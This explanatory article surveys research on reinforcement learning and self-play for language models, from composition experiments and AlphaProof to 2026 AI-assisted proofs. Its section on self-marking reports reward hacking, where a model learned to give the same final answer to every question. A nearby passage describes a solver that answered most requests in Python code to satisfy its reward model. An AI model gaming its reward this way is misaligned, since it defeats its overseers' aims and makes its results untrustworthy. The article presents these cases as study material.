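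Training on short combinations also helps larger models with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs scored 69%, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show greater reliability but not necessarily wider coverage.

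Some combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, the target 12 has the balanced solution (5 + 7) × (3 − 2), and the target 10 has the lopsided solution 2 × (3 + (7 − 5)). Reinforcement learning enabled models to solve puzzles with more numbers and with solution shapes they hadn't seen. The models learned balanced shapes first and remained weak on lopsided shapes like the one for 10, where most of the operations are nested on the right.

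One objection to Yuan and colleagues' result is that their model may have already learned how to combine operations during pretraining, and only needed to apply this to new functions. Web text is full of procedures in which one step feeds the next. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports the objection. Its problems chained together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the model had first imitated some two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without such examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

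### When knowing every part isn't enough

Qu's experiment helps explain why these results differ. Versions of three small language models received different amounts of supervised training on F and G, then the same reinforcement learning. The test problems were 150 sequences of two to four operations that used both functions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Every version except the first, which had never learned G, could do F and G separately almost without error.

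| Supervised training | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, G and 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| F, G and 300 combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Learning both functions made no difference to this model until it had also been shown some combinations of them. Another Qwen model failed in the same way. A Gemma model with the same training, however, went from no successes on the test problems to a pass@1 of 48%. Qu found that before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as 6 correct answers in 128,000 attempts, which was apparently enough to get learning started.

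Qu uses these results to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Can do each part | Produces complete solutions | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Yes | Yes | Mainly higher pass@1 |
| Composition-limited | Yes | Rarely or never | Higher pass@1 and pass@k if training ever samples a success, otherwise none |
| Acquisition-limited | No | Rarely or never | Little until other training supplies the missing part |

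The boundaries between regimes depend on how many answers the training run samples, so the same model can be in different regimes in different runs. Yuan and colleagues' model and the one in *Select and Improve* presumably both started in the composition-limited regime, the first with occasional successes and the second with none.

The results support Qu's emphasis on complete solutions more than the emphasis on separate parts. Some models learned F alone, and then 300 combinations. They could still hardly ever do G on its own, but they sometimes used it correctly inside a longer solution. Reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. A test of the separate parts would have placed these models in the acquisition-limited regime. Qu accepts that measuring the parts hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that measuring complete solutions doesn't, and the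 tasks were very simple.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found a similar pattern in mathematics. It applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Teaching the separate skills first can still help. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned the separate skills before reinforcement learning on combinations scored 36.9% on the zero-shot test. Supervised training on the combinations alone gave 10.5%.

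### Shortcuts absent from the training data

Reinforcement learning can also turn several steps into one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on an invented language with rules for replacing letters. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" can be reduced to "a" in two steps. In the pretraining data, each step applied one rule, more or less at random. The model later had to reduce a string to a given letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit on 40% of the training problems and most of the test problems.

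With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest of five levels and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to replace "bae" with "a" directly and to apply separate rules at the same time, although the reward checked only the format and the final letter. Such shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500, so a short training run would have missed them.

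Repeatedly training the model to imitate its own successful answers improved it faster than GRPO at first, but then the gains levelled off. A successful answer may contain an illegal replacement that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that too. GRPO also learns from failed answers, so an illegal replacement that is more common in them becomes less likely.

The pretraining data still mattered. The model developed shortcuts readily only if it had often seen several reductions in a row. When the data contained a similar number of reductions but more of them were isolated, the model developed far fewer shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model provides ingredients and reinforcement learning builds procedures from them.

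They found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the length limit, but very few of the longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, a step that training had never required. This works because "Y xor Y" is always false.

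The length limit makes these gains look larger than they might without it. Many of the unsolved problems needed only a few more steps than the limit allowed, so a base model with room for those steps might solve some of them by the slower method. Reinforcement learning added a more efficient method. That can be a real advance, as when mathematicians turn a long argument into a lemma, but it is different from reaching an answer that the base model couldn't reach at any length.

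### Longer runs and more samples

Most of these models are tiny, and their tasks are artificial. The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project tested whether ordinary language models gain more from longer training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes the project as evidence that reasoning can keep improving over thousands of training steps. ProRL's developers also argued that long training enabled models to solve some problems that the starting model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

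The run eventually leveled off. *RLVE* (2025) reports that the second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and following instructions. Another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 points. Switching to a new collection of automatically checked tasks raised it by 3.37 points in 1,100 hours. The new tasks weren't designed to resemble the benchmarks, so the model probably learned something general from them.

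*BroRL* (2025), a successor to ProRL, attributes the plateau to too few samples per problem. In its experiments, a stalled model improved again when trained with more. This fits the view that learning depends on occasional successes, which larger groups of answers are more likely to include. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

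The follow-up results show that a plateau can end with further training, but average benchmark scores are weak evidence of new abilities. The ProRL model also started from a version of Qwen already trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so even a real expansion of abilities would be relative to that version.

### A few examples from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tried to help models with problems that give no reward at all. In each of three rounds, the researchers sampled up to 256 answers to every training problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then had it imitate 20 to 43 worked solutions to problems it had rarely or never solved, which came from an unnamed teacher model. Next, they trained it with GRPO on a range of problems, including some difficult ones and usually enough easier ones to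 provide rewards.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points on three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a problem on all 256 attempts. The trained versions solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved, so the number of unsolved cases fell to 350.

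These counts may be unreliable. For one of the models, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems, but the model's pass@256 scores imply 53. The starting scores are also strangely low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 5 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME with 256 attempts at each. The test may have cut off long answers or rejected their format, in which case some of the gain came from learning to give shorter or correctly formatted answers. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

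How much the teacher contributed is unclear, because no run used the curriculum without a teacher or the teacher without reinforcement learning. Each model saw between 60 and 103 worked solutions, too few to teach it the answers to hundreds of test problems. But the teacher's instructions called for a check halfway through, an alternative approach and a final review, and a model could learn these habits from a few dozen examples and use them on any problem. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can expand coverage without reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that the combination works, but doesn't establish that reinforcement learning would have worked alone.

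### Agents that search for information

Zhai and colleagues looked for new abilities in a model that could search a small set of documents. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" takes two searches, because the model has to find out who the director is before it can look up their nationality. No number of attempts with a single search each can replace two searches in a row, so they use pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts with up to $T$ rounds of searching each.

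They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by GRPO on 200 questions and another by imitating expert solutions to the same questions. The table gives the number of test questions, out of 100 of each kind, that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts:

| Type of question | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
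| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On dependent searches, the base model did slightly better with a single attempt, scoring 36.3% compared with 33.5% after reinforcement learning. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and its lead then grew, whereas in mathematics the base model usually overtakes the trained one as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues call the result on dependent searches a genuine expansion of the model's abilities.

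The evidence that training added an ability is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the five, because a model that solves a question once in 64 attempts on average will still fail all 64 about 37% of the time. In mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, each model solved three questions that the other didn't.

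The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is stronger. Reinforcement learning solved nine questions with dependent searches that imitation didn't, while imitation solved only one that reinforcement learning didn't. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation had also narrowed the model's approach. Over 64 attempts at a question, the model trained by imitation tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

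Neither the base model nor the one trained by reinforcement learning benefited from more than two rounds of searching, so the training hadn't taught longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting the base model's existing strategies towards those that more often led to a correct answer. If the gain is real, reweighting made some rare strategies common enough to succeed within a practical number of attempts.

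### Beyond the base model or beyond people?

The controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning adds new abilities under fairly specific conditions. Earlier training has to teach the model usable steps but leave room for improvement on the complete task. The reinforcement learning problems have to require combining those steps, and at least a few sampled answers must succeed. Training must then be long and varied enough for the model to extend those successes to harder problems. If no answers succeed, easier problems or a few demonstrations can help, but any improvement is then partly due to the demonstrations if they were used.

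Whether this counts as exceeding human data depends on what the data contained. Zhang and colleagues' model was trained on problems with at most 10 operations in pretraining and at most 14 in the most successful reinforcement learning runs, yet it learned to solve some with 15 to 20. It went beyond its training data, but people could already solve such problems. The AIME problems in the curriculum study also have published solutions. These results are cases of expansion, the narrowest of the three senses of exceeding human data, and none of them is evidence of valuable novelty.

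The mechanism doesn't depend on whether a person has already solved the problem, though, because a checker gives the same reward for a known combination of steps as for a new one. If people have written down all the necessary steps but never combined them, a model could find the combination the same way Yuan and colleagues' model learned $f(g(x))$. The main obstacle is getting a first success, because successes are likely to be much rarer on a research problem than on a task that combines two string operations.

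In these experiments, people also supplied the tasks and the means of checking answers, either directly or through programs they had written. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods on a scale from people judging every answer to an idealised loop in which the model, its tasks and its rewards develop together. Even in that loop, people may supply the goals, initial data and tools.

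AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, but random text almost never contains a correct proof. Language models therefore need human data to reach a starting point from which some attempts succeed, though reinforcement learning could still take them beyond that data.

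## Can a language model improve by self-play, as AlphaGo did?

Language models can improve by self-play if something outside the model, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, checks whether each attempt succeeded. When a model evaluates its own work, the early gains often level off or reverse. Almost all self-play systems for language start from a model pretrained on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play.

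In Go, the rules and a copy of the program provide an equally strong opponent, an endless supply of new positions and a definite result. Language has no ready-made equivalents, so researchers usually give the model two roles, a *proposer* that sets tasks and a *solver* that attempts them. The proposer replaces the opponent, its tasks replace the new positions, and a check on the solver's answer replaces the final score.

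Some methods called self-play can't take a model past its training data, even in theory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) gives the example of SPIN, which trains a model against its own previous version. SPIN provably converges to the distribution of the training data, so at best the model learns to imitate that data perfectly.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a loop in which Python does all the checking. One round goes as follows:

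1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. It might write a program that adds up the primes below a given number, with 20 as the input.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects the task if the program fails, gives two different outputs or uses a forbidden package. Otherwise the output, here 77, becomes the correct answer.
3. The model tries several times to predict the output without running the program. An attempt earns 1 if it matches Python's output and a penalty if it doesn't.
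4. The proposer earns 1 minus the share of attempts that were correct, or nothing if all or none were. If 3 in 10 attempts give 77, it earns 0.7.

An algorithm then uses both rewards to update the model. In other tasks, the model has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from a few examples. Python tests that program on examples the model hasn't seen. The first task in the loop was a program that returns its input unchanged.

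A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of programming and mathematics benchmarks. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best similar model trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 though it had practised only on programs.

This gain is less dramatic than it looks, because raw base models do badly on these tests. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of its general 7-billion-parameter model already scored 37.0 in mathematics and 46.7 overall. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points from the loop, compared with 4.5 from reinforcement learning on existing mathematics problems. The scores also come from single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the models solved anything that their base versions couldn't.

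### Playing against itself in words

Another approach keeps a real opponent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The rules decide who wins, and the model trains on the result. The researchers then tested the models on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and compared self-play with imitating 25,000 games by a larger model:

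| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The games probably made these models better at using what they had learned in pretraining, since noughts and crosses can't have taught them any algebra. For example, the models may have got better at working through cases one at a time, which Liu and colleagues found them doing in both the games and the mathematics. This explanation would also account for the smaller gains of the last two models, which had already had such training and improved by only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

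The choice of opponent mattered, as it did in Go. A model trained against a fixed version of Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its benchmark scores levelled off once it had found moves that Gemini couldn't counter. In self-play, the win rate stayed between 50% and 52%, and a game's result gives the most information when the players are evenly matched.

Programs and games don't cover ordinary requests, such as those for advice or explanations. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, a project at Meta, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write requests that it would answer badly, then try to answer them well. A separate reward model, trained to predict preferences, scored the answers. When GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, the trained model won 40.6% of the time. Ties count separately, so the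 original would win a third of the time against itself. Reinforcement learning on existing requests reached 40.9%, and adding self-play afterwards raised this to 43.1%.

Some runs degenerated, and with one reward model the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whatever the question. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having a frozen copy of the original model grade the clarity and usefulness of each exchange. They accept that, without a verifiable reward, the quality of the reward model limits how good the solver can become.

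### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the closest counterpart to AlphaZero. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its equivalent of a board position is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes that list. The program loses one point for each tactic, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

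A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses the suggestions and estimates. Text allows too many possible tactics to list, so the search samples a few and samples more where a line looks promising. When a tactic splits a goal into two parts, both must be proved, so the search follows a rule that Go doesn't need and concentrates on the part that looks harder.

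AlphaProof's training had three stages:

- In pretraining, the network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
- It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- In the main stage, reinforcement learning, it tried to prove or disprove statements and learned from its successes.

The last stage needed a large supply of problems because mathematics, unlike Go, has no single starting position. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because the program could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. A scheduler favoured statements that the program solved only some of the time, which kept the difficulty close to its ability, as playing an equal opponent does in Go.

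Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof discards its failed attempts and trains the network to reproduce the tactics in proofs that Lean has accepted, mixed with 10% human examples. The network is still imitating examples, but more and more of them are its own proofs. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. This is good evidence that training expanded what AlphaProof could solve, at least within the amounts of search tested.

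For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem itself. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and the program practises on these alongside the original. The table shows the share of problems solved, with computation measured on Google's AI chips:

| Computation per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam (undergraduate) problems |
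|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so the comparison overstates the benefit of training on variants. Each tenfold increase in computation added 4 to 5 points during the search and 5 to 6 points during the later training on variants. Longer searches might have produced much of the same gain, although Hubert and colleagues report that training on variants often solved problems that more search did not.

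At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of training on each. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and a separate program solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean. Where a question asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, most of which AlphaProof quickly refuted. This was the first medal-level result by an AI system, and AI has since solved open research problems.

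### Choosing useful problems

AlphaProof got its variants from a fixed model. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a solver soon learns to solve everything a fixed proposer can produce. If the proposer keeps learning and is rewarded only for difficulty, it eventually writes complicated but useless statements.

The method starts with 3,323 target problems in Lean. For each one the solver hasn't yet solved, the proposer writes an easier, related problem. The proposer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver can't solve the problem or the problem is among the easiest 30%. The second comes from a *guide*, a frozen copy of the starting model that judges whether the new problem is relevant to the target and cleanly stated. Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposer's problems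 eventually required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with less than 10% of the targets.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to care about relevance. It treats theorems as points on a map, where two theorems are neighbours if any prover that is good at one is about as good at the other. Self-play can then reach a hard theorem through a chain of neighbours, just as practice on short problems leads to longer ones, but difficult problems elsewhere on the map don't help.

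In the experiment, the proposer's problems were useless unless the proposer could see the targets. With the targets and the guide, the solver made progress on 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, and eventually proved almost 10% of them. The guide added little, with a projected final success rate of 67.1% with it and 65.5% without. Such projections can easily be off by a point.

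This 7-billion-parameter solver proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the larger model had four attempts at each problem. The smaller one had used 6.3 million attempts in all, including those on practice problems, or about 1,900 per target. It had also been through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean before the experiment began. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because both methods started from the same model.

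### When the model marks its own work

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without any outside check on its answers. The model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and each answer earned a reward if it matched the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the base model's accuracy. On the largest set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The algorithm had worked correctly, because giving the same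 answer every time is an optimal policy under this reward.

The method depends on a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that judging answers is easier or more reliable than producing them. A vote among 32 answers is often right when a single answer is wrong, so the model can learn from the vote. As training makes the answers agree, the vote becomes no better than a single answer, and the gap disappears. In the primes example, there is never a gap, because 78 wins the vote from the start.

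A simple model shows how a judge can help at first and do harm later. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are correct. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and only 10% of most wrong ones, but it always accepts one type of mistake, which makes up 5% of the answers. After each round, the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers in the proportions in which they occurred. (The numbers are invented.)

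| Rounds of training | Correct | Mistake the judge always accepts | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 1 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| 3 | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| 30 | 8% | 92% | 0% |

The judge is right more than 85% of the time at the start, yet the model ends up worse than it began because the judge consistently ranks one mistake above a correct answer. If the judge made errors at random, the share of correct answers would keep rising. In line with this, *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training on a checker's verdicts retains most of its benefit even when up to 15% of them are wrong.

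A proof checker makes no such consistent mistake, provided the statement means what its writer intended. Python is nearly as reliable, but only if the program always gives the same output. Pu and colleagues tested how much this condition matters, using a loop like the one in *Absolute Zero*. The base model predicted program outputs correctly 14% of the time. When Python rejected programs that failed or gave varying outputs, accuracy rose to about 70%, even if the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the solver's reward came from running the program. The proposer had filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays numbers.

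Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the tasks matters more than the reward and is enough to keep training stable. It is doubtful that filtering is enough in general. Shafayat and colleagues used problems with definite answers from existing collections, and rewarding agreement still led to collapse. One difference is that Pu and colleagues penalized departures from the base model ten times as strongly, which may have prevented the same collapse or only delayed it.

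A stable self-play loop can still run out of useful new tasks. Late in Pu and colleagues' training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were both valid and of suitable difficulty, and the solver stopped improving. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a proposer can keep producing tasks that look different but exercise the same skill.

### Training on a model's own output

A related worry is *model collapse*. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that if each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one, rare material disappears first and the output eventually degenerates. On the Everest question, 10% of people gave the correct answer of 70°C. If the next model learns from only 20 sampled answers, there is a 12% chance that none of them is 70°C. That model will never give the correct answer, and neither will any model trained on its output. Real training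 sets are far larger, but some facts in them are so rare that they can be lost in the same way.

Selecting answers with an outside check changes this. If someone measures the boiling point on the summit and keeps only the answers that match, the next model will answer 70°C every time. AlphaProof trained mostly on its own output for about a million steps and kept improving, because every proof it learned from had passed Lean's check. The check adds information the model didn't have. But it can select only from the answers the model samples, so it doesn't bring back an answer that has disappeared.

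### Fields without a checker

Many important tasks have no equivalent of Lean. Yang and colleagues mention creative writing and open-ended questions, where several answers may be good and their quality can depend on taste or on consequences years later. Once work is beyond expert level, the people judging it may need a model's help to find mistakes. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that the same lack of verification makes proposers stagnate. A question in English may make no sense or have no answer, whereas every position reached under the rules of a game is valid.

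A model can act as the judge, but the errors it misses then become the favourite mistakes in the table. Some researchers have tried using another model to evaluate the judge, but that model can miss errors too. Bailey and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that people learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly, so perfect verification may not be necessary. The calculation above partly supports them, since the model improved from 10% to 59% with an imperfect judge. But someone then has to notice when to stop, which requires some independent evidence of quality. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, recommend a small set of problems with known answers.

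Experimental science lies somewhere in between. An experiment can test a model's claim independently of the model, but it may take months, whereas Lean can check millions of proofs in that time.

### Starting with human text or without it

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and science, and that new discoveries are by definition missing from it. They expect future systems to learn mostly from acting in the world, with rewards based on the measurable consequences of their actions rather than on people's opinions of a plan. The essay doesn't rule out starting with human text, since one of its examples, AlphaProof, did so.

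Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to go further. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government investor, says that the company is building agents that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin summarise the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." They suggest that such a system could rediscover language and science and then surpass them. An announcement from NVIDIA, which is working with the company on its computing systems, says that the easier problem of AI, building systems that know what people know, is now largely solved. These are the ambitions of a new company and its backers, and there is no evidence yet that the approach works at this scale.

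Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an essential foundation for AlphaProof because so little formal mathematics is available to learn from. Random tactics, like random text, would almost never produce an olympiad proof.

One small exception in mathematics is Minimo, a program that begins with only axioms and learns to prove theorems using a tree search like AlphaZero's. It invents its own conjectures under constraints that keep them all well formed, so some are easy enough for an untrained prover. This is similar to Go, where even random games have a winner. People still supply the axioms and the rules of logic, and such a program may not move towards the mathematics that people care about.

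The difficulty is greater for language itself. Agents trained without human data might well invent a language, but it wouldn't be English, and they couldn't learn from self-play what people mean by their words. The Diplomacy program DORA, which also learned without human data, had a similar limitation, since it cooperated well only with copies of itself. Go also gives little reason to think that human data does lasting harm, since AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far stronger than any person.

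## Have models produced results no person had, and how much is owed to reinforcement learning?

In 2026, models proved hundreds of theorems that no person had proved, including the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. How much of this is owed to reinforcement learning is much harder to say, because the models also had the help of published mathematics, long computation, proof checkers and human guidance, and their developers have said little about how they trained them.

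*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

### The new results

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number $t$, about one number in every $\ln t$ is prime. Adding up $1/\ln t$ for all $t$ up to $x$ therefore gives an estimate, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, of how many primes there are up to $x$. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. The hypothesis guarantees that the error always stays small. If $N(x)$ is the true number of primes, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

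$$|N(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a written version would have filled more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files and running two independently written programs that check the logic. Both accepted the proof, which assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

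A second result settled how fast a computer can multiply two grids of numbers, called matrices. The schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications for grids with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so doubling $n$ takes eight times as much work. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes only seven times as much. By 2024 researchers had reduced the factor to about 5.2, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.371 instead of 3. The exponent can't be lower than 2 because the answer has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

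The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that doubling $n$ takes about 4.76 times as much work. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that an unreleased OpenAI model showed in October that methods can get arbitrarily close to this exponent, and in November that none can beat it. The November proof is by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to repeatedly compress networks that test whether a list contains repeats, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number 9/4 than by a proof of any exponent above 2.

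The October result was part of a collection of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the prompt told the model to solve the problem in full even if it was "open".

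International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes one manuscript that proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. This result implies that the error in estimating the number of primes up to $x$ grows no faster than roughly $x^{7/8}$, whereas the full hypothesis gives roughly $x^{1/2}$. Before October, nobody had proved such a bound with any exponent below 1. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

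### Do the proofs only recombine known ideas?

Some mathematicians accept that the theorems are new but say the ideas behind them are not. Their best examples come from ten results that OpenAI produced with a model called Astra and published in August. One showed that at least one group (a structure mathematicians use to study symmetry) isn't "sofic", which means that simpler groups can't approximate it in a particular way. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Another result, on packing balls in high-dimensional space, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own. Miller accused the company of misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected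 of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

Miller's complaint is a good reason to credit the argument to its real source, but the improved packing bound was still new. It is harder to say whether a proof made from published parts goes beyond human data, but if it doesn't, then most human mathematics doesn't either. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with Ricci flow, a technique Richard Hamilton had introduced 20 years earlier. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using Ken Ribet's result that it would follow from a different conjecture.

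A fairer test is whether the combination was hard to find, and for the non-sofic group it probably was. Both papers had been in print for seven years and the question was well known, yet specialists had not combined their ideas. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". The proof looks like a research-level version of the result in the $f(g(x))$ experiments, in which a model learned to combine skills that it had only used separately.

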